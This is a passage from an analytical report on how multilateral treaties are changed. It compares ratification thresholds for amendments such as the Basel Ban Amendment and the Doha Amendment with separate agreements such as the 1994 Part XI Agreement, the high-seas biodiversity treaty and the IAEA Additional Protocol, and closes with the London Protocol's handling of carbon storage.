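When Croatia ratified, 97 parties had accepted the amendment, according to the Basel Action Network's *Global Ban on Exporting Hazardous Waste to Developing Countries Becomes Law* (2019). Of these, 66 were parties to the convention in 1995 and 31 had joined since. Under the current time approach, the amendment would have been 44 acceptances short. Even if all 87 original parties had accepted it, the total would have been 118, which was still too few.

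If an amendment needs acceptance by three quarters of a treaty's current parties, every four new parties raise the number of acceptances required by three. New parties therefore help an amendment only if more than three quarters of them accept it. The Basel Convention gained a hundred parties between 1995 and September 2019. They raised the number required under such a rule by 75 but supplied only 31 acceptances.

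The fixed time approach has disadvantages too. None of those 31 acceptances counted towards the threshold, and any 22 of the original parties could have blocked the amendment indefinitely by not ratifying it. If the clause had required 66 ratifications from any parties, the ban would have entered into force earlier. A fixed number is therefore usually the better choice for a treaty that is likely to gain parties. If nearly every state has already joined, it makes little practical difference whether the threshold is based on current or original membership.

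### The nuclear material amendment

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered material in international transport. The 2005 amendment extended it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. The amendment also required parties to criminalize acts such as nuclear smuggling and sabotage.

The United States first proposed amending the convention in 1998, according to Bunn's *US Failure to Ratify Key Nuclear Security Conventions*. The IAEA's *States Agree on Stronger Physical Protection Regime* (2005) reported that the amendment would need ratification by two thirds of the 112 parties, which would have been 75. But the depositary based the threshold on current membership, which had grown to 152 parties by 2016, raising the threshold to 102. Nicaragua's ratification met it that April, according to the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement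 to Enter Into Force on 8 May*. By February 2015, 84 parties had ratified, so a fixed threshold of 75 would have brought the amendment into force at least a year earlier.

The other main cause was the need for new criminal laws, and the United States is the best-documented case. The Senate approved ratification in September 2008, but two administrations decided not to deposit the instrument until Congress had updated the criminal code. The Obama administration first sent Congress a draft law in March 2010. Reif (2015) reports in *Obama Signs Nuclear Security Legislation* that the House of Representatives passed versions in 2012 and 2013, but two senior senators disagreed over whether the law should allow the death penalty and wiretaps. In 2015 the House attached the provisions to an unrelated surveillance bill, which passed in June. The United States ratified on 31 July, almost seven years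 after the Senate's approval.

Bunn argued at the time that the United States' delay in ratifying made it far harder for the country to press other governments to ratify, and predicted that once it ratified, enough others would follow to bring the amendment into force. The amendment gained 18 ratifications between February 2015 and April 2016, which fits the prediction. But governments had also been under pressure from a series of nuclear security summits, the last in spring 2016. Participants at the 2012 summit had pledged to seek entry into force by March 2014.

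In 2025 the convention had 165 parties, and 138 of them had joined the amendment, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*.

### The Doha Amendment

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. The Doha Amendment set new ones for 2013 to 2020, with an overall goal of 18 per cent below 1990 levels. The parties adopted it on 8 December 2012, just over three weeks before the new period began.

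The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol needed acceptance by three quarters of the protocol's parties, or 144, and would enter into force on the ninetieth day after that. Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment therefore entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period its targets covered. Governments could pursue those targets voluntarily in the meantime, but the amendment was not in force for anyone for almost the entire period.

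The acceptance threshold was poorly designed because it counted every party, although only developed countries had targets. Most of the acceptances therefore had to come from states without targets. The IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, lists fifteen acceptances between August 2019 and October 2020, from countries including Angola, Bolivia, Egypt, Jamaica and Zambia. None of the fifteen had a target under the amendment. Accepting it would have changed little for their governments, which may be why many took so long.

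A clause could instead have required ratification by a set number of states with targets, so that the amendment's entry into force depended on support from the countries that had to act. The entry into force of the 1987 Montreal Protocol similarly depended in part on its parties' share of world consumption. The risk is that states with targets could then block the change, so such a clause works best when most of them want it.

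### Living with two versions of a treaty

The Ban Amendment shows how two sets of obligations coexist under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Austria and Australia both belong to the group of countries that the ban covers, but the Basel Action Network's *Country Status* table for April 2026 shows that Austria had accepted it and Australia had not. Austria must therefore prohibit exports of hazardous waste to Algeria, which has also accepted the ban. Australia remains under the original rules, which allow such an export if Algeria consents. Algeria can still refuse, because the original convention lets every party prohibit imports.

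Angola is a party to the convention but had not accepted the ban. Austria must still stop exports to Angola, because the amendment prohibits exports to every country outside the listed group and Austria owes that duty to the other parties that have accepted the amendment. Angola has no right under the amendment to demand that Austria comply. For this kind of obligation, the exporting state's ratification matters most.

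A developing country that ratifies the ban takes on no new duty to restrict imports, but its ratification counts fully towards the threshold. Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea had still not ratified the amendment when it reached the threshold (Rural 21, 2019).

Under Article 40(5), a state that joins a treaty after an amendment has entered into force is presumed to accept the amended text. A state that joins before then has to accept the amendment separately. Andorra accepted the Basel Convention's ban amendment on the day it joined the convention in July 1999. Armenia joined that October and had still not accepted the amendment in April 2026. A long delay before entry into force therefore increases the number of parties that join under the old text and have to accept the amendment separately.

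The split can close over time. In 2007, 59 parties to the Montreal Protocol had still not ratified its Beijing Amendment. By April 2026, the amendment had 197 parties, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

### What the delay buys

Ratification gives each parliament a chance to refuse an obligation and to decide how the state will carry it out. The nuclear amendment required the United States to make certain acts crimes, so Congress had to decide how to punish them and what powers investigators should have. Few people would want a government to settle those questions by staying silent at an international meeting. House members agreed to remove the disputed death penalty and wiretapping provisions from their bills, which set a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

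A government that has ratified an amendment also cannot easily complain later that others imposed the obligation on it. This matters most for costly obligations that future governments will have to maintain. The phase-down of HFCs, for example, runs into the 2040s, and China, India and the United States have each expressly consented to it.

But much of the delay in these four cases had little to do with scrutiny. Bunn blamed the American delay partly on disputes over unrelated issues and a lack of sustained attention from senior officials. The parties to the Basel Convention spent years arguing over how to count acceptances, which did not help any parliament judge the merits of banning waste exports. Delay is useful when legislators are examining the obligation, but time spent waiting for a place on their agenda is mostly wasted. Delay also reduces legitimacy, because it can leave a large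 majority under rules that it has already voted to replace.

Governments can reduce the harm by acting before an amendment binds them. By 2019 many developed countries had banned exports of hazardous waste, and many developing countries had banned imports, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019). Early action works when a state can achieve something alone, but is less useful when each government fears that its competitors will gain by waiting.

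### Recognising an amendment that is stalling

Dividing the number of ratifications still missing by the recent rate shows roughly how long an amendment will take to reach its threshold. The IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 80 Ratifications* (2017) reported ten acceptances between late September 2016 and 8 August 2017, which left 64 to go. At that rate, the amendment would have reached its threshold in early 2023, more than two years after its targets expired. The pace then improved, and the total had reached 95 by about the end of 2017, so such a projection is better as an early warning than as a forecast. If the threshold depends on current membership, the calculation should use the change in the number still missing, which can grow even as more parties ratify.

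It also helps to look at which states have not ratified and why. If a main sponsor has not ratified, as with the United States and the nuclear amendment, other governments have an easy excuse to wait. If the missing states have no objection but lack lawyers or parliamentary time, practical help may be enough. The Basel secretariat offers legal advice and workshops, and the 2011 decision encouraged regional meetings and studies of what ratification would involve for particular countries. Such help will not persuade governments that oppose the amendment, so supporters should count them separately and check whether the threshold can still be reached without them.

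Amendments can go years without entering into force. This has happened to two amendments to the London Protocol on dumping at sea, one on exporting carbon dioxide and one on marine geoengineering. A protocol updating the Council of Europe's data protection convention has also been slow to gather ratifications.

The most useful question to ask a government that has not ratified the amendment is which step it has reached. If its parliament has approved the amendment, the remaining work may take only weeks. If it is still drafting the necessary laws, supporters can ask for a date and offer to help. If several important governments have not begun two or three years after adoption, supporters can consider whether the willing states could move faster through a separate agreement.

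## Adding a protocol or implementing agreement

When the parties to a treaty cannot agree to amend it, or cannot wait for enough ratifications, those that are willing can conclude a protocol or implementing agreement under it. Whether they call it a protocol or an implementing agreement makes no legal difference.

### When a separate treaty is the better choice

A separate treaty doesn't change the parent treaty's text, so its supporters don't have to use the parent's amendment procedure. They set their own conditions for entry into force, and governments that oppose the new treaty keep the parent treaty as they ratified it. Supporters can also admit states that never joined the parent treaty and create new institutions that only the new treaty's members run and pay for.

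States can add a protocol or implementing agreement to a treaty even if the treaty doesn't provide for one. In *Further Development of the Law of the Sea Convention*, Boyle contrasts that convention with framework treaties such as the 1985 ozone convention, which set general duties and leave the detail to protocols. The Law of the Sea Convention makes no formal provision for protocols, but its implementing agreements work in much the same way. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons relies on protocols even more heavily, with a separate one for each class of weapon.

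A parent treaty may limit what some of its parties can agree among themselves. Article 311 of the Law of the Sea Convention, in the United Nations' *Part XVII Final Provisions*, sets much the same conditions as the Vienna Convention's default rules, chiefly that such agreements leave the other parties' rights and duties intact. It also protects the basic principles of the Law of the Sea Convention. An agreement that only adds duties for its own members should easily meet these conditions.

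An amendment is better when the old and new rules cannot operate side by side, for example when all the parties elect one council or pay into one budget. If the problem fits an existing annex, listing it there is far less work than creating a separate treaty.

### From mandate to first meeting

The 2023 agreement on high-seas biodiversity went through every stage that a large separate treaty is likely to need. Most of the dates come from IISD's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026).

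| Step | High-seas agreement |
|---|---|
| States study the problem and look for gaps in the law | Working group created in 2004 |
| They agree which topics belong in the negotiation | Four topics, June 2011 |
| A body with the authority to do so orders a binding treaty | UN General Assembly, 2015 |
| A committee recommends elements of a text | 2016 to 2017 |
| A conference negotiates and adopts the text | September 2018 to June 2023 |
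| States sign and ratify | From September 2023 |
| A commission drafts rules for the new institutions | April 2025 to April 2026 |
| The treaty enters into force | January 2026 |
| The parties hold their first conference | January 2027 |

Early decisions determined much of the final agreement. In 2011 governments agreed to negotiate four topics as a package: marine genetic resources, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and help for developing countries. Governments that mainly wanted protected areas therefore also had to settle how to share the benefits of genetic resources. In its 2015 mandate, the General Assembly added that the process should not undermine existing treaties and organisations, and the final text made this a duty.

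### The unused amendment articles

Under Article 312 of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, parties could propose amendments only from November 2004, ten years after the convention entered into force. The UN Secretary-General convenes a conference if at least half the parties agree within 12 months, and the conference must exhaust all efforts at consensus before it votes. Article 313 allows amendment without a conference, but a single objection within 12 months defeats the proposal.

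Under Article 316, most amendments then need ratification by two thirds of the parties or by 60 parties, whichever is greater. The convention has 172 parties, so such an amendment would now need 115 ratifications. It would bind only the parties that ratified it. In 2005, Boyle thought these obstacles made amendment unattractive and noted that nobody had yet proposed one.

The high-seas agreement needed only 60 ratifications to enter into force. By late November 2026 it had at least 105, which would still have been too few to bring an amendment into force.

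### Seabed mining: a change in substance

The clearest example of using a separate treaty in place of an amendment is the change to Part XI of the convention, which covers deep seabed mining. Part XI declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and creates the International Seabed Authority to control mining there. The United States and other industrialised countries accepted the general principle but rejected much of the detail, including production limits and compulsory transfers of technology.

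In November 1993 the convention received its 60th ratification, so it would enter into force a year later. Nearly all of the 60 parties were developing countries, so the new Authority would have started without most of the states that could mine the seabed or pay for its work. Amendment could not solve this in time, because Article 314 requires the Authority's council and assembly to approve changes to the mining rules, and neither body would exist until the convention was in force.

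Governments had been discussing problems with Part XI of UNCLOS informally under the Secretary-General since 1990. On 28 July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Article 2 requires states to read the agreement and Part XI "as a single instrument", and the agreement prevails if the two conflict. Its annex states that several provisions of Part XI "shall not apply", including those on production limits and compulsory technology transfer. The agreement did not change the common heritage principle, which Article 311 of UNCLOS forbids the parties to amend.

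Boyle concludes that the 1994 Implementation Agreement amends the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in effect, though not in form. The negotiators had considered a protocol of amendment and rejected it. Many developing countries had fought hard for Part XI, which governs deep seabed mining, and could probably accept "implementation" more easily than an open reversal.

#### Getting everyone under the new rules

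The Authority could not operate under two sets of mining rules, so the drafters made it hard for states to remain under the old ones. Any state that ratified the convention after July 1994 automatically accepted the agreement as well. An existing party that signed the agreement under a simplified procedure became bound after a year unless it objected. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* lists sixteen states that became bound in this way, including Nigeria, Jamaica and Iceland.

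The agreement had 153 parties in that record, so nearly twenty parties to the convention have never formally accepted it. These states take part in the Authority under the new rules anyway, and Boyle reports that other states assume they have acquiesced. That assumption is practical, but taking part is weak evidence of consent, since their only alternative was to stay away from an organisation they had already joined.

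The drafters also used provisional application, which means applying a treaty before it enters into force. States that had supported the agreement in the General Assembly were to apply it from 16 November 1994, the day the convention entered into force, unless they gave notice that they would not. Brazil, Denmark, Mexico and Sweden were among those that gave notice. The others applied it as far as their national laws allowed. The new rules were operating less than four months after adoption, although the agreement did not enter into force until 28 July 1996. Parties to the London Protocol on dumping at sea later used provisional application for their amendment on exporting carbon dioxide.

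To enter into force, the agreement needed the consent of 40 states, including at least seven with an early stake in seabed mining, five of them developed countries. It therefore depended on several of the states it was designed to attract. If those seven had not consented by 16 November 1998, provisional application would have ended.

The United States, the most important country to win over, signed the agreement and applied it provisionally. The agreement reserves a council seat for it as the country that had the largest economy in 1994. But the treaty record shows no American ratification, and provisional membership of the Authority could not continue after November 1998. Concessions that remove a government's stated objections may still not win the domestic votes it needs for ratification.

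### Fish stocks: new duties without replacing old ones

Many fish move between the 200-mile zones that coastal states control and the high seas, where any state may fish. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required the states concerned to cooperate over these stocks but gave little detail on how. The General Assembly called a conference in December 1992, and the conference adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement by consensus in August 1995.

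The agreement must be interpreted consistently with the convention and does not override any of its provisions, but it adds a good deal to them. Its parties must be more cautious when scientific information is poor. Where a regional fisheries organisation manages a stock, only states that join the organisation or apply its rules may fish for it. Inspectors from one party may board another party's fishing vessels on the high seas in the region. Boyle finds that the freedom to fish under the agreement differs significantly from the traditional freedom in the convention.

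Any state may join the Fish Stocks Agreement, even if it has not joined the convention. The United States, a major fishing country that had stayed outside the convention, ratified the agreement in 1996 and so accepted detailed duties on fishing. But only parties to the convention may join the seabed agreement. Negotiators can reasonably treat the two agreements differently, because an outsider can follow fishing rules without belonging to the convention's institutions, while the seabed agreement mainly reorganises one of those institutions.

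The agreement entered into force in December 2001, after 30 ratifications. It had 66 parties in 2007 and now has more than 90. China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet, signed in 1996 but had not ratified it 25 years later. The provision on boarding was the most controversial part of the agreement, and such a provision is most valuable when it covers the fleets of the governments that most dislike it.

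The agreement may still affect states that do not join it. The General Assembly has urged all states to follow several of the agreement's principles, and a tribunal might use them to interpret the convention's general duty to cooperate. The tribunal could not, however, use them to let inspectors board a non-party's ships.

### Biodiversity on the high seas

The agreement on high-seas biodiversity took much longer. Governments adopted it on 19 June 2023, after nearly two decades of talks. The 60th state ratified on 19 September 2025, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, and the agreement entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. IISD (2026) counted 83 parties and 145 signatories on that day.

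The first 60 ratifications took two years, and 23 more arrived during the 120-day wait. China, Japan and Brazil all ratified in December 2025. Governments that join early can vote on the rules of the new institutions, which probably explains some of this rush. The treaty reached 100 parties on 23 September 2026, after Germany, Canada and Australia ratified (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). Nigeria followed on 24 November (allAfrica, *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN*, 2026).

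Several important states had not joined the agreement when it entered into force. In January 2026, NE Herald's *A new UN Treaty could change the world's oceans forever* reported that the United States and India had signed but not ratified, and that the United Kingdom's parliament had not finished approving ratification. Russia had not signed, citing concern for existing organisations. Walters (2026), in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*, reports that South Africa was also still outside the agreement in late November and would probably not have a vote when the first conference opens.

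#### What the first conference has to settle

The parties meet for the first time in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. The preparatory commission was supposed to give them finished drafts, but it could not agree on the conference's rules of procedure, the terms of reference for the expert bodies or the financial rules. One dispute is over whether a single party can block an outside organisation from observing the meetings. Belgium, Chile and China are bidding to host the secretariat.

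The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, counted 104 parties to the BBNJ agreement in late October, 22 of them African (*African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*, 2026). A state must deposit its ratification by 12 December to be a party when the conference opens. Some decisions, such as rules on sharing benefits from genetic resources, need three quarters of the votes if consensus fails. With Nigeria, African states make up about 22 per cent of the parties. If five more joined and no other states did, African states would have more than a quarter of the votes and could block such a decision together.

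New institutions also take time to become useful. The institute expects the fund for training and technology to take at least two years to start operating, and the parties may not elect the scientific body until their second conference. A year after entry into force, the parties will still be setting up the institutions they need to create a protected area.

#### The duty not to undermine existing bodies

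Other organisations already regulate much of what happens on the high seas. Regional bodies manage fishing, the International Maritime Organization regulates shipping, and the Seabed Authority controls mining. Article 5 of the high-seas agreement requires parties to interpret and apply it in a way that does not undermine these bodies or the treaties they work under.

The agreement does not define "undermine". On a narrow reading, the conference must not make those bodies less effective, so it could adopt conservation measures that support their work. On a broader reading, it must not act on any subject they have the power to regulate. China's declaration is closer to the broader reading, since it states that the agreement must not undermine the other bodies' "competence or operation" (reproduced in *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, Verdragenbank, the Dutch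 government's treaty database). Brazil's declaration calls for measures that neither undermine nor weaken existing mechanisms.

Governments negotiated the agreement because existing bodies left gaps, so the narrow reading fits its purpose better. But the conference has limited powers under either reading. If a measure falls within another body's competence, the conference can recommend that the body adopt it. Parties that belong to that body must promote the agreement's objectives there, but members that are not parties to the agreement may outvote them.

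The duty probably made the agreement easier to adopt by reassuring governments that value existing fisheries bodies. But it also means that a protected area may still depend on a separate decision about fishing, which is often one of the main pressures on the area.

The agreement also lets individual parties opt out of a decision on a protected area. According to Fietta's *The BBNJ Agreement enters into force* (2026), a decision becomes binding after 120 days except for parties that have objected in writing. Unlike under the Basel Convention, an objection must rest on one of three grounds: the decision conflicts with the agreement or with the objector's rights under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it discriminates unjustifiably against the objector, or the objector cannot practically comply. The objector must also take alternative measures of equivalent effect as far as it can, and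 renew its objection every three years. Other treaties with opt-outs could copy these rules so that governments have to keep justifying their objections.

#### Türkiye as a party from outside the convention

Türkiye has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention and has long-running maritime disputes with Greece and Cyprus. It ratified the high-seas agreement on 16 January 2026, the day before the agreement entered into force. Article 5(3) of the agreement provides that joining it does not affect a non-party's legal status in relation to the convention.

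The agreement refers repeatedly to rights and duties under the convention, so Türkiye had to explain what those references mean for a state that isn't bound by the convention. In its declaration, Türkiye interprets them as the equivalent rights and duties that non-parties hold under customary international law. It also chose the International Court of Justice for disputes about the agreement and excluded some sensitive disputes, such as those over maritime boundaries, from the convention's compulsory procedures.

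The declaration could reduce what the agreement covers because Türkiye understands the high seas, for this purpose, to begin 200 nautical miles from the coast. No point in the Mediterranean is that far from land, so on this reading the agreement would apply to none of the sea's surface waters. Other parties could answer that the high seas begin wherever a coastal state's claimed zone ends, and some Mediterranean states have not claimed a full 200 miles. The agreement forbids declarations that change its legal effect, a point Türkiye itself makes about other states' declarations. The disagreement will matter if anyone proposes a protected area in the Mediterranean.

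Admitting non-parties is still worthwhile. Türkiye now has duties on impact assessment and genetic resources that it would not have had under an amendment to the convention. Drafters who want such members should state plainly that joining does not imply acceptance of the parent treaty, and should define important terms in the new text instead of borrowing the parent treaty's definitions.

### Nuclear inspections: sorting measures by legal authority

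Before negotiating a separate treaty, governments should work out how much they can do without one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did this systematically in the 1990s. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire them, and each concludes a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA check its nuclear material.

Iraq had such an agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that the country had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. The agency's inspectors had been checking the material that Iraq declared, and most of the secret work was in places they had no routine reason to enter.

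In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2. Its staff divided the possible new measures into two groups, according to whether the existing safeguards agreements already provided the necessary authority.

| Subject | Existing authority was enough | New authority was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for nuclear traces | Swabs in places inspectors could already enter | Swabs in other places |
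| Information | More detail on nuclear facilities, including closed ones | Uranium mines, research without nuclear material, and the manufacture of key equipment |
| Access | Unannounced inspections at agreed points in declared facilities | Any building on a nuclear site, and other locations |

The legal argument for the first group was that safeguards agreements cover all nuclear material in a country, whether or not its government has declared it, so better methods of checking for that material could fall within what the country had originally consented to. But an agreement that gave inspectors access to particular places could not reasonably be read as giving them access to a factory with no nuclear material.

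The IAEA's board let the staff start using the first group of inspection methods in June 1995. A committee then negotiated a model text for the second group, and the board approved this Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Separating the groups let inspectors use some new methods two years earlier, and use them even in countries that later refused the protocol.

Under the protocol, inspectors normally give a government 24 hours' notice of a visit, or as little as two hours when they are already on the site. Each state concludes its own protocol with the IAEA, so a protocol can enter into force without a minimum number of ratifications. Australia signed the first in September 1997 and brought it into force that December.

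#### Uptake and disputes

About 40 states had a protocol in force by the end of 2003, and about 140 by 2022. Important gaps remained, as Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not signed one. For a state without a protocol, the IAEA can conclude that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but it has too little information to conclude that there was no undeclared material.

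Governments disagree about whether the protocol is optional. The United States and European governments argue that a safeguards agreement and a protocol together are now the proper standard for verification. Brazil, Egypt and others maintain that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only the safeguards agreement. They also object to accepting more inspections while nuclear-armed states keep their weapons and Israel remains outside the treaty. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the parties agreed that concluding a protocol is each state's sovereign decision. This supports the legal position of Brazil and Egypt but does not settle whether inspections without a protocol are adequate.

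Suppliers have tried to discourage states from refusing a protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, made a protocol a general condition for supplying uranium enrichment technology. It allowed a regional inspection arrangement as a temporary alternative to accommodate Argentina and Brazil.

A government that applies a protocol provisionally, without ratifying it, can stop quickly, often when inspectors most need its cooperation. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and applied it on that basis, then stopped in February 2006 after the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. It resumed in January 2016 as part of a nuclear deal and stopped again in February 2021.

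The measures based on existing authority have caused disputes too. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility. Under the earlier rule, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran accepted the change in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule, because its parliament had not ratified the new one. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend the arrangement unilaterally. In 2009 Iran disclosed that it was already building an enrichment plant at Fordow. The IAEA had the better legal argument, but its inspectors had not received the design information when they needed it.

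An organisation copying this approach should list, for each measure, the provision that authorises it and the strongest objection to that reading. It can start on the measures that are clearly authorised. A disputed measure may be safer in the new treaty, even if lawyers think the old one covers it, because a government that has ratified the measure will find it harder to deny the duty later.

### Speed, legitimacy and the states that stay out

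| Treaty | Start of talks to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Open to states outside the parent treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining, 1994 | 4 years | 2 years; applied provisionally after 4 months | No |
| Fish stocks, 1995 | Under 3 years | 6 years 4 months | Yes |
| High-seas biodiversity, 2023 | Nearly 20 years; 8 from the 2015 mandate | 2 years 7 months | Yes |
| Nuclear Additional Protocol, 1997 | Over 3 years | Separate date for each state | No, a safeguards agreement is required |

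A separate treaty saves time mainly after adoption, because negotiators can set a low threshold for entry into force or let the text apply provisionally. Reaching agreement is still slow when governments disagree about what they want. Negotiators in the seabed talks, unlike those in the high-seas talks, were under pressure from a deadline, because they knew from November 1993 when the unamended rules would take effect. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme put similar pressure on the IAEA's members. Supporters of a new treaty can rarely create such a deadline, but they can look for one.

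Consent to these treaties is mostly strong, because each member chose to join and many needed their parliament's approval. It is weaker for the old parties that never accepted the seabed agreement. Provisional application also involves weaker domestic approval, because a state can take part before its parliament has approved the agreement. Austria, for example, declared in 1994 that it would take part in the Authority's work while its parliament was still considering the agreement. A time limit like the one in the seabed agreement makes this easier to justify, since it stops a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent by default.

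Because states are free to stay out, these treaties may have a hundred parties and still lack a country whose fleet or laboratories cause much of the problem. Negotiators can attract states by offering votes on early decisions, access to a fishery, or technology that suppliers withhold from non-members. They can also require certain states to ratify before the treaty enters into force, but this risks giving those states a veto, as with an amendment. A low ratification threshold and an early start are usually better if the other states can achieve something useful on their own. If a reluctant state could undo the benefit by carrying on as before, negotiators have good reason to spend longer on terms it will ratify.

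## Several routes tried under one treaty on dumping at sea

Most of the evidence so far compares routes across different treaties, so a difference in speed may be due to the parties or the subject rather than the procedure. The two global treaties on dumping waste at sea allow a closer comparison. Between 2006 and 2019, largely the same governments used an annex, an interpretive resolution, amendments to the articles and provisional application to deal with new activities meant to slow climate change.

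### Two activities the drafters had not considered

The London Convention of 1972 regulates the dumping of waste at sea from ships, aircraft and platforms. States that join the stricter London Protocol of 1996 follow it in place of the Convention. In October 2024, the Convention had 87 parties and the Protocol had 55, with 101 states belonging to at least one, according to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting and the Nineteenth Meeting* (2024). The International Maritime Organization (IMO) provides the secretariat for both.

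The Protocol prohibits dumping anything not listed in its Annex 1, and it defines dumping to include storing waste in the seabed. The drafters were not thinking of carbon capture and storage, in which companies collect carbon dioxide from factories or power stations and inject it into rock deep underground. Because carbon dioxide was not on the list, the Protocol banned storing it under the seabed. Bankes reports in *Provisional Application of an Amendment to the London Protocol* that the ban was generally thought to be unintentional.

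Ocean fertilisation raised the opposite problem, because the text arguably allowed an activity that many governments wanted to control, rather than banning one that they wanted to allow. The technique involves adding iron or another nutrient to the sea so that more plankton grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it down as they sink. Under both treaties, placing matter in the sea for a purpose other than disposal is not dumping, as long as it does not conflict with the treaties' aims. A company that scatters iron to make plankton grow is not obviously disposing of waste.

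### Carbon storage through the annex

The Protocol's parties added carbon dioxide from capture processes to Annex 1 at their first meeting, on 2 November 2006. They set three conditions: the gas must go into rock beneath the seabed, it must be overwhelmingly carbon dioxide, and nobody may add other waste to it for disposal.

An annex change takes effect for each party no later than 100 days after adoption, unless that party declares that it cannot accept the change. This one entered into force on 10 February 2007, exactly 100 days after adoption, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, and Bankes reports that it bound every party. Under the Basel Convention, the equivalent period runs from the depositary's notice rather than from adoption, and that notice once took two years to arrive.

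The procedure worked quickly again when the parties removed sewage sludge from the list in 2022. The change entered into force on 15 January 2023 for all parties except Canada, China and Finland. At the 2024 meeting, Finland said its parliament still had to approve the change, although Finnish law already prohibited dumping sludge. China said its domestic procedures were under way, and Canada said it had already accepted the change.

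### Ocean fertilisation by resolution

In 2008 the parties to both treaties resolved that the treaties cover ocean fertilisation. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that the parties distinguished research from deployment. Under the resolution, research may fall outside the definition of dumping and go ahead under certain conditions, but governments should treat deployment as dumping, and it "should not be allowed". In 2010 the parties added a framework for assessing whether a project is legitimate research.

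The resolution needed no ratification and covered the Convention as well as the Protocol, whereas an amendment to the Protocol cannot bind the 46 states that belong only to the Convention. But "should" is weak language for a prohibition, and governments disagree on the legal force of such a resolution.

That disagreement became clear in 2024, when a legal working group proposed a resolution on newer techniques. These included adding alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, sinking seaweed or crop waste, and making the sea surface more reflective. The group wanted the parties to confirm which techniques the treaties already covered. The United Kingdom opposed discussing the draft at that stage, saying that a resolution is binding and that the parties had not agreed which techniques were in scope. Japan argued that resolutions are not binding, that new obligations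 require an amendment, and that the text should avoid the word "agree" because it implies a legal commitment. The United States wanted better definitions first. Germany and the Netherlands supported the draft.

Ocean Visions, a network that promotes research on using the ocean to remove carbon dioxide, also urged the parties not to act. Its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024) described the draft as adding techniques to an annex of the Protocol, whereas the working group had presented it as an interpretation of existing rules. Some delegations rejected the network's claim that the draft would burden research.

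The meeting settled for a general statement. In 2025 the parties told a correspondence group to keep working on how the treaties apply and to report in October 2026, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*. The 2008 resolution had dealt with one technique, and the parties found it much harder to agree on several that had unsettled definitions and that companies were already testing.

### An amendment to allow exports

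The 2006 change mainly helped countries with suitable rock under their own seabed. Article 6 of the Protocol bans exporting waste for dumping, so a country without such rock could not send its carbon dioxide to one that had it. Switzerland, which has no coast, later told the parties that it absolutely needed this rule to change.

On 30 October 2009 the parties adopted the London Protocol's *2009 Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol* (2009) to allow exports of carbon dioxide for storage if the countries concerned have an agreement or arrangement that allocates responsibility for permits. In the same resolution, they used interpretation for a related problem, noting that carbon dioxide moving across a border underground after injection is not an export for dumping, so Article 6 does not prohibit it. This interpretation needed no ratification, but the parties could not plausibly have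 applied it to carbon dioxide carried by ship to another country.

University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains that the amendment enters into force 60 days after two thirds of the parties have accepted it, and only for the parties that have accepted it. The protocol has 55 parties, so 37 must accept. Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol* lists 16 acceptances, the latest from Japan in December 2025. Growing membership explains almost none of the delay, since the two states that joined after the 2019 meeting raised the requirement only from 36 to 37. Six governments in total accepted the amendment in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would reach the threshold around the end of 2032, 23 years after adoption.

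One obstacle to carbon storage disappeared in 100 days and the other remains because the two articles are drafted differently. The Protocol's ban on dumping refers to a list of exceptions, which the parties can extend through the annex procedure, but its ban on exports has no such list. If the drafters had allowed exports of any material listed in an annex for that purpose, the parties could have used the faster annex procedure for carbon dioxide in 2009.

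### Applying the amendment before it is in force

In 2011 the International Energy Agency examined six ways around the stalled amendment, including an interpretive resolution, provisional application, a separate agreement among willing parties, and carrying out storage projects through states outside the Protocol. None produced a result for eight years. The Netherlands and Norway proposed provisional application on 2 August 2019, and the parties adopted it on 11 October.

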